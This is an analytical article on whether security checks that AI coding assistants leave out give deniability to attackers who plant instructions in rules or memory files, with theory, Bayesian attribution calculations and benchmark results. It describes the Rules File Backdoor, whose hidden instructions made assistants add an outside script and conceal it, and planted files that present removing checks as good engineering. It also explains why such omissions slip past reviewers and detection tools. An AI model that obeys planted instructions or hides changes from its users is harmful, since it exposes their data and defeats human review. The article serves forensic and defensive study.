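# Plausible deniability of missing security checks in AI-generated code

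## Missing checks, hidden instructions and the deniability claim

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model to write and change software in response to requests in ordinary language. A developer might ask for a page that shows a customer's invoice, and the assistant may produce code that works but doesn't check whether that customer is allowed to see that invoice. A security check that the code needs but lacks is an omission.

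AI coding assistants leave out security checks without anyone asking them to, as human programmers do. An attacker can also plant text that leads an assistant to leave out a check when it reads the text, which is called an induced omission. The resulting code may be identical in both cases. Deniability is the degree to which a deliberate flaw can pass as an accident. This section examines the claim that omissions have a lot of deniability, while inserted malicious code (code that someone added to give an attacker access or data) has little. If the claim is true, the code alone is not enough for attribution, which means establishing what caused a flaw and who is responsible for it.

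### Input validation, access checks and CWE numbers

Input validation means checking that data from outside a program has the form and range the program expects before the program uses it. Properties worth checking include size, type, syntax and consistency with other data. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the main catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a shop. The price of an item is fixed at 20.00, the customer enters a quantity, and the program multiplies the two and charges the result. The code does not reject negative quantities, so a customer who enters one receives money instead of paying it.

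An access check confirms that a user may perform a given action on a given piece of data, whereas a login only establishes who the user is. MITRE's *CWE-862* gives the example of a bulletin board with private messages. The program requires a valid name and password, then displays whichever message the user requests by number. It doesn't check that the user is the message's recipient, so any member can read everyone else's messages.

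The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue that assigns a number to each type of weakness, such as CWE-862 for missing authorization and CWE-20 for improper input validation. Researchers, software vendors and makers of scanning tools can use the numbers to be sure they mean the same thing. A number identifies the type of defect without specifying its cause, although MITRE describes how each type typically arises. The causes it mentions for CWE-862 are all honest mistakes: designers never planned the check, a single-user program later acquired many users, or developers wrongly assumed that an attacker could not alter certain inputs.

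### One invoice endpoint in three versions

An endpoint is an address at which a server answers one kind of request. The endpoint below receives the number of an invoice, together with the identity of a user who has already logged in, and returns the invoice. This version contains an ownership check:

```
def get_invoice(invoice_id, user):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
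        return error("not allowed")
    return invoice
```

The same endpoint without the check:

```
def get_invoice(invoice_id, user):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    return invoice
```

And with the check in place but a hard-coded bypass beside it:

```
def get_invoice(invoice_id, user):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id and user.email != "jd@example.net":
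        return error("not allowed")
    return invoice
```

A reader of the checked version would infer that its author had thought about a customer asking for someone else's invoice, because comparing the invoice's owner with the user has no other purpose.

The unchecked version supports far fewer conclusions. MITRE's *CWE-639*, which dates from 2008, long before AI assistants, contains almost the same example. A website lists each customer's own invoices, but an attacker can bypass the list and request any invoice number, and the program will display that invoice. MITRE explains that the developer had not considered every value the number could take. The sample code does protect against SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into an input field, so the imagined developer was careful about one danger and overlooked another. A real developer could equally have written the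 same code because they believed another part of the program compared owner and user, because they were following an instruction, or because they wanted the security hole.

A missing check may not be a flaw. Some functions are meant for everyone, and MITRE warns that automated tools that look for missing authorization may flag them by mistake. A reader has to establish that the invoices were supposed to be private before asking why the ownership check is missing.

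A reader who finds the bypass would naturally infer that its author intended the effect, because someone chose that email address and no ordinary requirement of an invoice page explains its presence. The address also points towards a beneficiary, whereas the unchecked endpoint exposes the invoices to every logged-in user.

Someone can want the effect without being malicious. MITRE's *CWE-912*, the entry for hidden functionality, covers intentionally malicious code but also shortcuts that developers leave in for their own convenience, such as hard-coded accounts. If the address belongs to the company's support desk, the bypass is probably just bad practice. If nobody at the company recognises it, malice seems more likely. MITRE's narrower entry, *Embedded Malicious Code*, covers products containing code that "appears to be malicious in nature". That test depends on how the code looks, so it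 can't be applied to a check that was never written.

### How an assistant takes in a request

The points so far would also apply if a person had written the endpoint. When an assistant writes it, the developer's request is only part of what shapes the code. The assistant also collects material from the repository, the shared folder that holds a project's files and their history. This material can include existing code and an instruction file (also called a rules file or memory file), which is a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the assistant reads as guidance.

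Most instruction files contain routine guidance. The AGENTS.md website describes the file as a README for agents, a counterpart to the introductory document that human contributors read, and reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The site's samples include installation commands, a preference for single quotation marks and directions for running tests. In a large project, each subfolder can have its own file, and the one closest to the code being edited takes precedence.

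According to Anthropic's documentation, its assistant, Claude Code, loads the project's CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and passes the contents to the model as a user message, after Anthropic's own standing instructions. The file therefore has the same role as the developer's request. Teams share it through version control, so one person's change reaches everyone who downloads the update. Anthropic stresses that the model treats the file as context and may not follow its instructions, particularly if they are vague or contradict each other.

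Attackers can exploit the way assistants mix sources. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) described how assistants typically merge code from different contributors into a single prompt without marking who wrote which part. They surveyed seven major assistants and found that all gathered context automatically and none let the developer view, limit or log it. At least one product, Claude Code, now has a command that lists the instruction files in use and an option to log them.

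According to the AGENTS.md website, an explicit request from the user overrides anything in the file. This is a limited safeguard because it applies only when the request and the file conflict. A developer who asks for an endpoint that returns an invoice has not mentioned checking who owns the invoice, so guidance in the file to leave such checks to another component would not conflict with the request.

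### The Rules File Backdoor

Anyone who can change an instruction file can therefore try to influence other developers' code. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, warns that these files steer all the code the assistant later generates, and that a malicious pull request (a proposed change from a contributor) can alter them. A hidden instruction is text that steers the assistant without the developer noticing, because it is invisible, buried in a long file or phrased as ordinary guidance.

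*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 18 March 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, an attack that the firm Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. It targeted two widely used tools, the code editor Cursor and the assistant GitHub Copilot. The attack hid text in a rules file using Unicode characters that display nothing. A person who opened the file saw only harmless advice, but the model also received the hidden text.

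SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, a trade-press account, describes the file's visible and hidden instructions. The visible instructions called for good practice in writing web pages. The hidden instructions told the assistant to add a script from an outside address to every file, presented this as a company security requirement, and told the assistant not to mention it. When the researchers requested a simple web page, both assistants added the script without mentioning it in their replies.

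Karliner did not report how often the demonstrations succeeded, so they show that the route existed but not how reliable it was. Cursor said the risk was the user's responsibility and kept that position after receiving further details. GitHub also said that users must review the suggestions they accept, but on 1 May 2025 it began showing a warning on its website when a file contained hidden Unicode text. Such hidden characters are also evidence, because they stay in the file, where an investigator can find them.

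The script was an insertion, which matters for deniability. The assistants' silence removed one clue, but a developer who read the web page could still see a link to an unfamiliar site. Pillar advises reviewers to look for unexpected additions, such as references to outside resources and unusual imports, which suits that kind of attack. A reviewer who followed this advice exactly would pass the unchecked invoice endpoint, because it contains no additions. Karliner does mention that a malicious rules file might be used to disable input validation, but only in a list of further possibilities. The disclosure shows a way to deliver hidden instructions, but not that anyone had used one to produce a deniable omission.

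An instruction can also be disguised in visible text. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted files with no invisible characters, while the developer's own request stayed ordinary. The files avoided words like "security" and "attack" and presented the removal of defensive checks as sound engineering, on the ground that the component that first admits data is responsible for checking it. Some engineers sincerely hold similar views.

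### The claim in premises

The deniability claim can now be set out as an argument:

1. Coding assistants often leave out security checks when nobody has told them to.
2. Code with an induced omission looks the same as code with an accidental one.
3. Assistants rarely insert malicious code by accident, and such code looks deliberate to a reader.
4. Therefore a missing check is weak evidence about its own cause, and weaker than an insertion would be.

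Premise 1 concerns the base rate, which is how often an assistant leaves out a given check when nobody has told it to. Laboratory tests can measure this rate by giving assistants the same kinds of task and counting the missing checks, and inspections of software already in use can show whether the gaps survive into real products. Santos de Moura and colleagues take it as established that assistants write vulnerable code even without an attacker. Deniability, however, depends on the rate for the specific check, language and model. An attacker who wants the ownership check left out of an invoice endpoint benefits if that model often omits ownership checks in that language. If it almost never does, the missing check is surprising and invites questions.

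Evidence for premise 2 has to come from experiments that cause omissions on purpose and compare the results with ordinary output. Štorek and colleagues studied a related case, in which they planted code instead of an instruction. They made a small edit to shared project code that left the program's behaviour unchanged. GitHub Copilot then wrote a search function that put the user's text into a database query without sanitising it, although it had written a safe version before the edit. The flaw was an ordinary SQL injection weakness, and comparing sessions with and without the edit revealed its cause. Detection studies are also relevant, because a method that could reliably distinguish induced from accidental omissions by reading the code would refute the premise.

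One example cannot settle premise 2, because the premise could be true of a single function but false of the whole project. A single induced omission may match an accidental one character for character, but a hundred endpoints written under the same instruction may still form a pattern, for instance if every ownership check is missing while all other checks remain.

Premise 3 makes two claims, one about appearance and one about rarity. The entry on hidden functionality already weakens the claim about appearance, since a hard-coded account may be a convenience that somebody forgot to remove. Disputes over real flaws are the best test of this claim because they show whether experts who examined the same code agreed on what its author intended. An assistant might add a test account or a debugging shortcut unprompted, so testing the claim about rarity requires counting such additions, just as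 omissions need to be counted.

How strongly a missing check points to a planted instruction depends on how probable the missing check is with such an instruction compared with without one. The terms "often" and "looks the same" are too vague to make that comparison. An instruction that assistants mostly ignore would barely change the probability of a missing check, while one that they always obey could change it a great deal.

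The conclusion also covers only the code, so it applies to a reviewer who sees nothing but the finished endpoint. An investigator may also have the instruction file, the record of who changed it and when, and the session log, and may be able to run the task again without the file. This evidence can identify a cause that the endpoint conceals, but it may still leave the intention in doubt. Whoever wrote a file like those of Santos de Moura and colleagues could defend it as advice about where checks belong. An investigator who had proved that the file caused the omission would then have to show that the advice was dishonest.

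## Theory: deniable backdoors and what a missing check proves

Security researchers had to tell planted flaws from honest mistakes long before AI assistants wrote code. They call a planted flaw a backdoor, but for decades the word had no agreed technical meaning. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed defining it as a mechanism that subverts the purpose its maker disclosed to the computer's owner, runs without the owner's consent, and is controlled by someone undisclosed. Zdziarski conceded that a manufacturer could also leave a mechanism vulnerable on purpose, but thought this hard to demonstrate. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, developed a theory that covers this case, which they called a deniable backdoor.

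### Four views of one system

Thomas and Francillon describe a system as a finite state machine. Its states are the situations a program can be in, and its transitions are the permitted moves between states and the conditions for making them. The invoice endpoint, for example, has one state for having found the invoice, one for showing it, and one for returning an error.

They then distinguish four machines for the same system:

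- The developer's machine contains the states and transitions that the developer meant the system to have.
- The actual machine contains those that the finished program has.
- The expected machine contains those that a user assumes it has.
- The reverse-engineered machine contains those that an analyst reconstructs by reading the program and watching it run.

An ordinary administrator login appears in all four machines, but the unchecked invoice endpoint does not. Users expect the program to show them only their own invoices, but the actual program shows any invoice to anyone who has logged in. Leaving out the check therefore adds a transition, from finding someone else's invoice to showing it, that users don't know about. An analyst can find this transition by reading the code, but can't tell from the code whether it was also part of the developer's machine, which existed only in the developer's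 head.

A backdoor has four parts. The input source is where the attacker's data comes in, the trigger is the condition the data must satisfy, the payload is what then bypasses the program's normal protection, and the privileged state is the access the attacker ends up with. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a simple case. Attackers tampered with the official release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, so that anyone who gave a smiley face as their username got a command line with full control of the machine. The input source was the network connection, the trigger was the comparison with the smiley, the payload was the code that opened the command line, and the privileged state was full control.

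The hard-coded bypass in the invoice endpoint has the same parts. The input source is the user's email address, and the trigger is the comparison with one particular address. The payload is a single transition that skips the ownership rule, and the privileged state is access to other people's invoices. Thomas and Francillon treat such one-step payloads as a special case and give the example of a login that accepts one fixed password alongside the real ones.

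### Intentional, deniable and accidental

Their classification depends on whether the transition from trigger to payload is explicit. An explicit transition is part of the program's code, so an analyst can find it by following the code. A non-explicit transition arises only when an input makes the program behave in a way its code doesn't specify. Thomas and Francillon illustrate this with a login routine that copies the username and password into an 80-character buffer without checking their length. An entry that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can use a carefully constructed one to take control of the program.

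They define three classes:

1. An intentional backdoor has an explicit transition from trigger to payload. It is present in the developer's machine and the actual machine but absent from the expected one.
2. A deniable backdoor has a non-explicit transition, so it looks like a bug, but someone can argue on non-technical grounds that it was deliberate. It is present in the actual machine and absent from the expected one, and nobody can say for certain whether it is in the developer's machine.
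3. An accidental vulnerability also has a non-explicit transition, but there is no evidence of any kind that it was deliberate. It is absent from both the developer's machine and the expected one.

Thomas and Francillon hold that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability are technically indistinguishable. Every technical fact about the overflowing login concerns the actual machine, which is the same whether the programmer forgot the length check or left it out on purpose. The two classes differ only in the developer's machine, which the analyst cannot inspect. GitHub reached the same view from practice in its security report *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). It called a backdoor disguised as a bug a "bugdoor" and concluded that investigators need other indicators to establish intent.

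The definition of an accidental vulnerability treats a lack of evidence as proof that the developer did not intend the flaw. A flaw planted by a saboteur who left no trace would count as accidental, so the label is better read as describing what investigators know.

Investigators can sometimes find evidence of whether a flaw was deliberate. Thomas and Francillon suggest searching the version history for the change that introduced the flaw and its author, as in a failed attempt to backdoor Linux in 2003, and asking whether the change had a legitimate purpose. They also suggest looking for suspicious code, such as a fragment that only raises a user's privileges and that no normal path through the program reaches. They admit that these methods rely on human intuition and are not conclusive.

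An omission leaves even less evidence of intent, because there is no code fragment to examine. In one case study, Thomas and Francillon discuss a backdoor that Andriesse and Bos had built into the web server Nginx. Its trigger was a programming error involving uninitialised variables, and its payload was a set of instructions hidden inside other instructions. Thomas and Francillon consider the trigger deniable but the payload arguably intentional once someone finds it. An attacker who exploits a missing ownership check needs no hidden payload, because the endpoint's normal code returns the invoice.

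This deniability reduces the attacker's control. Thomas and Francillon point out that an attacker who uses a bug as a trigger can't decide how others will use it. The smiley face worked only for people who knew about it, but any customer who changes an invoice number can discover the missing ownership check. A missing check might even fail Zdziarski's test for a backdoor, since no particular undisclosed person controls it.

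### Where a missing check fits

The login routine overflows because it doesn't check the length of its input. A missing check like this easily fits the definition of a deniable backdoor.

A missing access check fits less well. The transition that exposes the invoice is explicit, because it is an ordinary line of code that returns the database result. Thomas and Francillon regard every backdoor with an explicit transition as intentional. But the endpoint's code has no trigger, because no line tests whether someone is requesting another person's invoice. The endpoint is therefore either an intentional backdoor or not a backdoor, depending on which feature a reader emphasises, and neither answer is satisfactory for such a common programming mistake.

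The difficulty also affects their real-world examples. They classify eleven known backdoors, find explicit transitions in all of them, and conclude that none is deniable and that the makers should be held responsible. Most contain a secret string that nobody would type by chance. But one is a D-Link router page that runs operating system commands for anyone, without a login. Another is a Western Digital storage device that treats a visitor as the administrator if a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the visitor's own browser, has its "isAdmin" field set to 1. A careless developer could have written the second by setting the cookie at login and trusting it from then on. MITRE lists the belief that an attacker can't alter a certain input among the honest causes of missing authorization.

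An explicit transition therefore shows that someone wrote the path, but not that anyone wanted strangers to use it. For access checks, it is more useful to ask whether the code contains anything whose only purpose is to grant the access. The bypass contains a comparison with one email address, which has no other purpose. The unchecked endpoint contains nothing of that kind, so in practice it belongs with the deniable cases.

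Later research on backdoors has mostly studied insertions. Kokkonis and colleagues still define a code-level backdoor as hidden functionality that a secret trigger activates. Their detection tool, Lily, runs a new version of a program on many inputs and raises an alarm if an input makes the program request kinds of operating system service that would not be expected from either its normal behaviour or the old version. An endpoint requests the same kinds of service whether it fetches the customer's own invoice or a stranger's, so Lily would have no basis for flagging the second case.

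### Whose intention counts

When an AI assistant writes the code, the developer's machine is no longer enough to distinguish a backdoor from an accidental vulnerability. The developer asked for an endpoint that returns an invoice and never meant it to serve strangers, so the developer's machine lacks the extra transition. By the definitions above, the result would be an accidental vulnerability, even if a third party had planted an instruction to produce it.

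The scheme needs a fifth view, that of whoever wrote the instruction. Thomas and Francillon come close to this when they note that some manufacturers unknowingly ship third-party software containing a backdoor. In that case, the company that delivers the flaw is not the party that wants it. The invoice endpoint's code could have arisen in three ways. The model may have left out the check unprompted, followed sincere advice that another component should do the checking, or followed the same advice from someone who hoped to read the invoices. The developer's machine and the actual machine are identical in all three cases. Only the instruction author's view distinguishes sincere advice from sabotage, and it does so without attributing intentions to the assistant.

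This also changes what the version history can show. If a person wrote the faulty code, that person is the natural suspect. But when an assistant wrote it, the endpoint's history shows the developer who accepted it, who may be the victim, so an investigator also has to examine the instruction file's history.

### How much one missing check proves

The theory shows that code can't prove intent, but it leaves open how much a missing check should raise suspicion. The likelihood ratio measures this. Let b be the base rate, the probability that the assistant omits this check when there is no planted instruction, and let q be the probability that it omits the check when there is one. The likelihood ratio is q/b, which is how many times as probable a missing check is with a planted instruction as without one.

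An investigator starts with some prior probability that an instruction was at work, based on everything except the missing check. Bayes' rule gives the updated, or posterior, probability:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × (q / b)
```

The odds of a claim are the probability that it's true divided by the probability that it's false, so a prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio, q/b, can't exceed 1/b because q can't exceed 1. If an assistant leaves out a check half the time without being instructed to, finding it missing can at most double the odds that there was an instruction, however effective that instruction would be.

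Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoice endpoints come from projects with a planted instruction that always works (q = 1). All 100 lack the check. If b is 0.13, so do 1,287 of the other 9,900. Of the 1,387 endpoints without a check, 100 have an instruction behind them, so the chance that any one of them does is about 7%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and priors, with q = 1. All the values are illustrative.

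| What the reader finds | Rate without an instruction (b) | Highest likelihood ratio (1/b) | Posterior from a 0.1% prior | Posterior from a 1% prior | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the assistant usually omits | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Check that it sometimes omits | 0.13 | 7.7 | 0.8% | 7% | 46% |
| Check that it rarely omits | 0.02 | 50 | 5% | 34% | 85% |
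| Inserted bypass | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the investigator learns almost nothing from the missing check. The posterior is only 1.3% because the investigator was already 99% sure of innocence beforehand, so it doesn't show that the omission was innocent. An omission is deniable in this sense when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so that finding it barely changes the investigator's opinion. The third row is worse for an attacker. An investigator who knows that the model almost never forgets this check has good reason to open the instruction files, even though innocence is still the more likely explanation.

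The 99% posterior for the bypass depends on the assumption that an assistant produces one innocently only once in 10,000 times. If assistants left convenience accounts in their code once in 100 times, the posterior from a 1% prior would drop to about 50%. With the original 1-in-10,000 rate, the bypass remains incriminating even if the instruction works in only one of ten attempts, since the likelihood ratio is still 1,000 and the posterior about 91%. If an instruction to leave out a check also worked one time in ten, and assistants left it out innocently 13% of the time, the ratio would be below 1 and the missing check would be slight evidence of innocence.

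The prior is harder to justify than the rest, because no count of recognised attacks can supply one for attacks that pass as mistakes. *2020 State of the Octoverse* reports that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories related to explicitly malicious behaviour. The main problem with using this figure as the prior is that a successful bugdoor is not explicitly malicious, so any bugdoors in the sample would probably have been counted among the other 83%. The sample also predates today's assistants and consists of published advisories, which are a selection of all flaws. An investigator can still report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own prior.

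### Which base rate applies

The calculation needs the rate at which assistants omit this particular check, and an average over all code can be badly wrong. Suppose assistants leave out half of all checks on average but only 2% of ownership checks on invoices. An investigator who starts with a 1% probability of a backdoor would arrive at 2% using the average, instead of 34% using the rate for ownership checks on invoices.

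In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), six models each attempted 450 programming tasks, and together they produced secure solutions 21% of the time. Success varied widely between tasks. No model solved 252 of them securely, and all six solved 19. If every task had been equally hard and the models had succeeded independently, all six would have failed on about 107 tasks and all six would have succeeded on practically none. Only 97 tasks, about a fifth, were close to the average, with one or two models succeeding. A failure on one of the 252 tasks was therefore expected and would be no evidence of interference, while a failure on one of the 19 would be surprising. The failures include both programs that did not work and programs with security holes, so these figures are not omission rates, but omission rates could be just as uneven.

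The task matters a great deal, but researchers disagree on how much the choice of model matters. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that when three models were given identical prompts, only three vulnerabilities were unique to a single model. It concludes that risk depends on the category of task. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, found larger differences. They had six models generate web applications, scanned the code and measured how consistently each model repeated the same flaws when it generated the same feature. The scores ranged from 31% to 51% across models. For account registration, four models scored 100%, one 67% and one 40%.

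The two findings are compatible because models can make the same mistakes at different rates. The calculation uses the rate, so an investigator should measure it on the model that wrote the code, in the version that was current when the code was written.

How often a model writes insecure code can also depend on the wording of the request and the surrounding code. When Kordonsky and colleagues rephrased a request without changing its meaning, the flaws only partly persisted, with persistence scores between 12% and 36%. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 23% of one set of scenarios securely when it wrote single functions and 42% when it worked in whole repositories, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed near 25%. A rate from isolated functions would be the wrong comparison for an endpoint in a large project.

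The right base rate is therefore how often this model omits this check when given the same request in the same codebase, without the suspected instruction. The existing code belongs in the comparison because, if the project's other endpoints have no ownership checks, an assistant that imitates them will omit the check even without planted text. Nobody will have published a rate this specific, so the investigator has to measure it by repeating the task.

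### Several missing checks

A single omission may be weak evidence, but investigators often find more than one. If omissions were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. With b = 0.13 and q = 1, one missing ownership check has a ratio of about 7.7, so three would have a combined ratio of about 455 and raise a 1% prior to 82%.

That calculation is valid only if the assistant decides independently whether to include each check. If one habit leads it to omit either all three ownership checks or none, the second and third omissions add no evidence and the posterior stays at 7%. In an intermediate case, where the assistant has a 70% chance of omitting each further check after the first omission, it omits all three in 0.13 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 6%, of uninstructed projects, and the posterior is about 14%.

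Programs written by language models tend to fail on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and compared which tests each pair of solutions failed. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance (6 × 5 / 30). On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. For unusual inputs, such as values at the limit of what a problem allows, the proportion rose to 72%. Failures overlapped more between solutions from the same model than between solutions from different models, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

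*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and made overlapping mistakes. Coding agents wrote 48 versions, which were tested on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A request for an invoice endpoint that never mentions ownership has a similar gap, and so does every endpoint written from it.

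Both experiments concerned functional errors in programs written for the same task, whereas an investigator wants to know about security omissions in different parts of one project. Kordonsky and colleagues provide closer evidence. They found that a model's recurring flaws carried over from one kind of application to another, which they attribute to the model's coding habits. Multiplying the ratios would therefore exaggerate the case against an instruction's author, perhaps enormously. It is sounder to estimate how often the uninstructed assistant leaves out all the checks in question together, and to use that single rate as b.

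Checks that are present are also evidence about whether the assistant was instructed to omit them. Suppose it obeys such an instruction 90% of the time and omits the check 13% of the time without one. A missing check then multiplies the odds that there was an instruction by 6.9. A check is present 10% of the time with the instruction and 87% of the time without it, so finding one divides the odds by 8.7. One ownership check in the right place would therefore more than cancel one missing elsewhere, and an investigator who listed only the gaps would overestimate the odds.

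### Weak and reliable instructions

Real instructions may be less effective than the perfect ones this section has mostly assumed so far. When Santos de Moura and colleagues planted their files, the change in the share of secure code ranged from an 8-point fall to a 6-point rise. They had only 36 tasks with one attempt at each, and calculated that they could not distinguish a shift of fewer than six tasks from chance, so a weak effect would look the same as no effect.

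A suspected instruction that an investigator has in hand can be tested on a larger sample, by running the same task many times with it and many times without it and comparing the omission rates. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs, n, for each of the two groups:

```
n = [ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b) + q(1 − q)) ]² / (q − b)²
```

Here p is the average of b and q. The constant 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The constant 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

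For example, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that one model's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt included a politically sensitive phrase. For these rates, the average p is 0.231. The first term in the brackets is 1.168 and the second is 0.499, so the square of their sum is about 2.78. Dividing this by the square of the difference between the rates (0.082² = 0.006724) gives about 414 runs per group. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each wording, and two groups of 250 would detect a rise of this size a little under 60% of the time.

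The required number depends mainly on the square of the difference, so halving the difference nearly quadruples the number. The table keeps the base rate at 19% and varies the strength of the instruction. The third column gives the estimated share of omissions under the instruction that would not have occurred without it, which is (q − b)/q if the instruction never causes the assistant to add a check.

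| Omission rate with the instruction (q) | Likelihood ratio of one missing check | Share of omissions due to the instruction | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.1 | 10% | 6,278 |
| 23.1% | 1.2 | 18% | 1,551 |
| 27.2% | 1.4 | 30% | 414 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 62% | 36 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 79% | 7 |

An attacker can't have both reliability and lasting deniability. An instruction that works nine times in ten is hard to infer from one endpoint, where the likelihood ratio is only 4.7, but anyone who finds the text can demonstrate its effect in an afternoon. The sample-size formula gives groups of seven runs, but it is a rough guide at that size, so a careful investigator would do more. An instruction that raises the omission rate by two percentage points would take more than 12,000 runs to confirm. Even then, the probability that it caused a particular missing check would be only about 10%,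 because nine out of ten such omissions would have happened anyway.

A weak instruction is a poor way to open one chosen endpoint, but it could suit an attacker who reaches many projects and doesn't mind which of them become vulnerable. Across 10,000 endpoints, the two-point rise would add about 200 omissions to the 1,900 that would occur anyway. No single victim could detect the rise, but a company with access to the code from all the affected projects, and from as many similar unaffected ones, would have enough data to see it.

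## Laboratory tests of how often assistants leave out checks

Researchers estimate the base rate of missing checks by giving assistants programming tasks that contain no planted text and testing the finished code. Results published in 2026 range from no security bugs to security holes in three quarters of working programs. That range is too wide for a single base rate, but the results are largely consistent when grouped by the type of check each task needed.

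### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Some of the highest rates come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, published in October 2026 by a team from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. The team started from 150 vulnerabilities that developers had introduced in real software. Of these, 115 came from public projects, and security experts modelled the other 35, all in Java, on flaws in their own companies' code. For each vulnerability, the team deleted the faulty code and asked an assistant to write it again, once as individual functions, once as whole files and once as a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks.

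The requests described only what the code should do. An AI model drafted them without seeing the fixes, and reviewers removed any wording that hinted at a fix or pushed towards the faulty design. The assistants could build and run the project, but they had no internet access and only one attempt per task. The team ran two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the program worked and one to attack it while it was running. To confirm that the attack tests depended on how the code behaved, the team tried them on vulnerable code with the text of the fix pasted in as comments, and dropped any case in which that code passed.

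Between 74% and 91% of the programs worked, depending on the model. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced a program that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks, and the weakest, Kimi-K3, did so in 16.4%. These two figures count broken programs as failures, so the share of working programs that the attack succeeded against is a better guide to omissions. Across the six models, that share was 76% (1,773 of 2,347).

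Seven of the vulnerabilities are CWE-639, the same type as the unchecked invoice endpoint. The models wrote 124 working programs for these seven, and 99 of the programs let the attack through. Not all of these failures are strictly omissions, because a program can also fail when its check is wrong. The team's experts read 120 failed attempts and found that one model, GLM-5.3, sometimes wrote a check but never called it.

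One of the six models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, also drafted the requests and helped write the tests. It came third, so this probably gave it little advantage.

### Tests that found few holes or none

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, reported nearly the opposite. They used CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Its tests also run the code and check both function and security. The paper mainly presents a new framework, and it measured ordinary assistants for comparison.

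They ran Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks, in five separate sessions each. The prompt asked it to verify that the code compiled and behaved as specified, but didn't mention security. The code was secure in 87.1% of sessions, and both working and secure in 86.7%. Of the 226 sessions that produced working code, 18 (8%) left a security hole.

Claude Code wrote insecure code in all five sessions on six tasks, which account for 30 of the 31 insecure results. On the other 42 tasks, it did so once in 210 sessions. The 13% average therefore describes none of the tasks well.

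Weaker models did worse on the same benchmark. Al Mamun and Uddin also tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, by sending them the tasks directly. Of the working programs these models wrote, 29% had a security hole. One task asked for a function that stores a user's text in a web response header. In all five attempts, Qwen3-Coder-30B failed to check the text for line breaks, which an attacker can use to add header lines.

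Dhuri (2026) reports an even cleaner result in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a November study of four assistants: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Dhuri built 20 small web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control, each with 57 to 123 lines in its main file. The assistants extended these applications in three steps. Automatic checkers then searched the 168 finished projects for eight classes of bug and raised 31 flags. Dhuri read each flagged line without knowing which experimental condition it came from, and judged all 31 to be false alarms.

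This shows that assistants can write small applications without the listed bugs, but it doesn't establish that they never leave out checks. Nobody reviewed the lines that the checkers passed, so the count excludes any hole they overlooked. Every flag concerned code that was present, either an exact comparison or the way a database query was put together. Checkers of this kind can easily miss the absence of an ownership check. The sample is also small. Dhuri's assistants completed 57 projects without any instruction file, and 57 clean projects are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. If the outcome depended only on the application, the evidence would amount to 20 cases, and the limit would rise to about 14%.

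### The same models on different tasks

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* and the CWEval study had no models in common, so differences between models may explain some of the gap between 76% and 8%. But the choice of tasks can produce a large gap even with the same model.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, tested the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 35B on several benchmarks with the same software around it. On 100 tasks derived from past vulnerabilities in real projects, 77% of the model's working programs were insecure. This is almost the same rate as in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which tested six much stronger models. On a second benchmark, which required writing 420 web application back ends from scratch, the rate was 45%. The third, SusVibes, has 186 Python tasks set in existing projects. On a subset of 78, the model produced 16 working programs, of which 10 were insecure.

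In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) had nine open-weight models write code for 31 security-sensitive tasks, then used text patterns to count which defences appeared. All 41 programs for storing passwords used a strong hashing function, which turns a password into a scrambled form that is slow to guess. Of the 41 programs for handling file uploads, only 41% limited the file's size, and 41% checked its type by the extension. A request for password hashing already specifies the defence, whereas a request for an upload handler leaves the size limit to the programmer's judgement.

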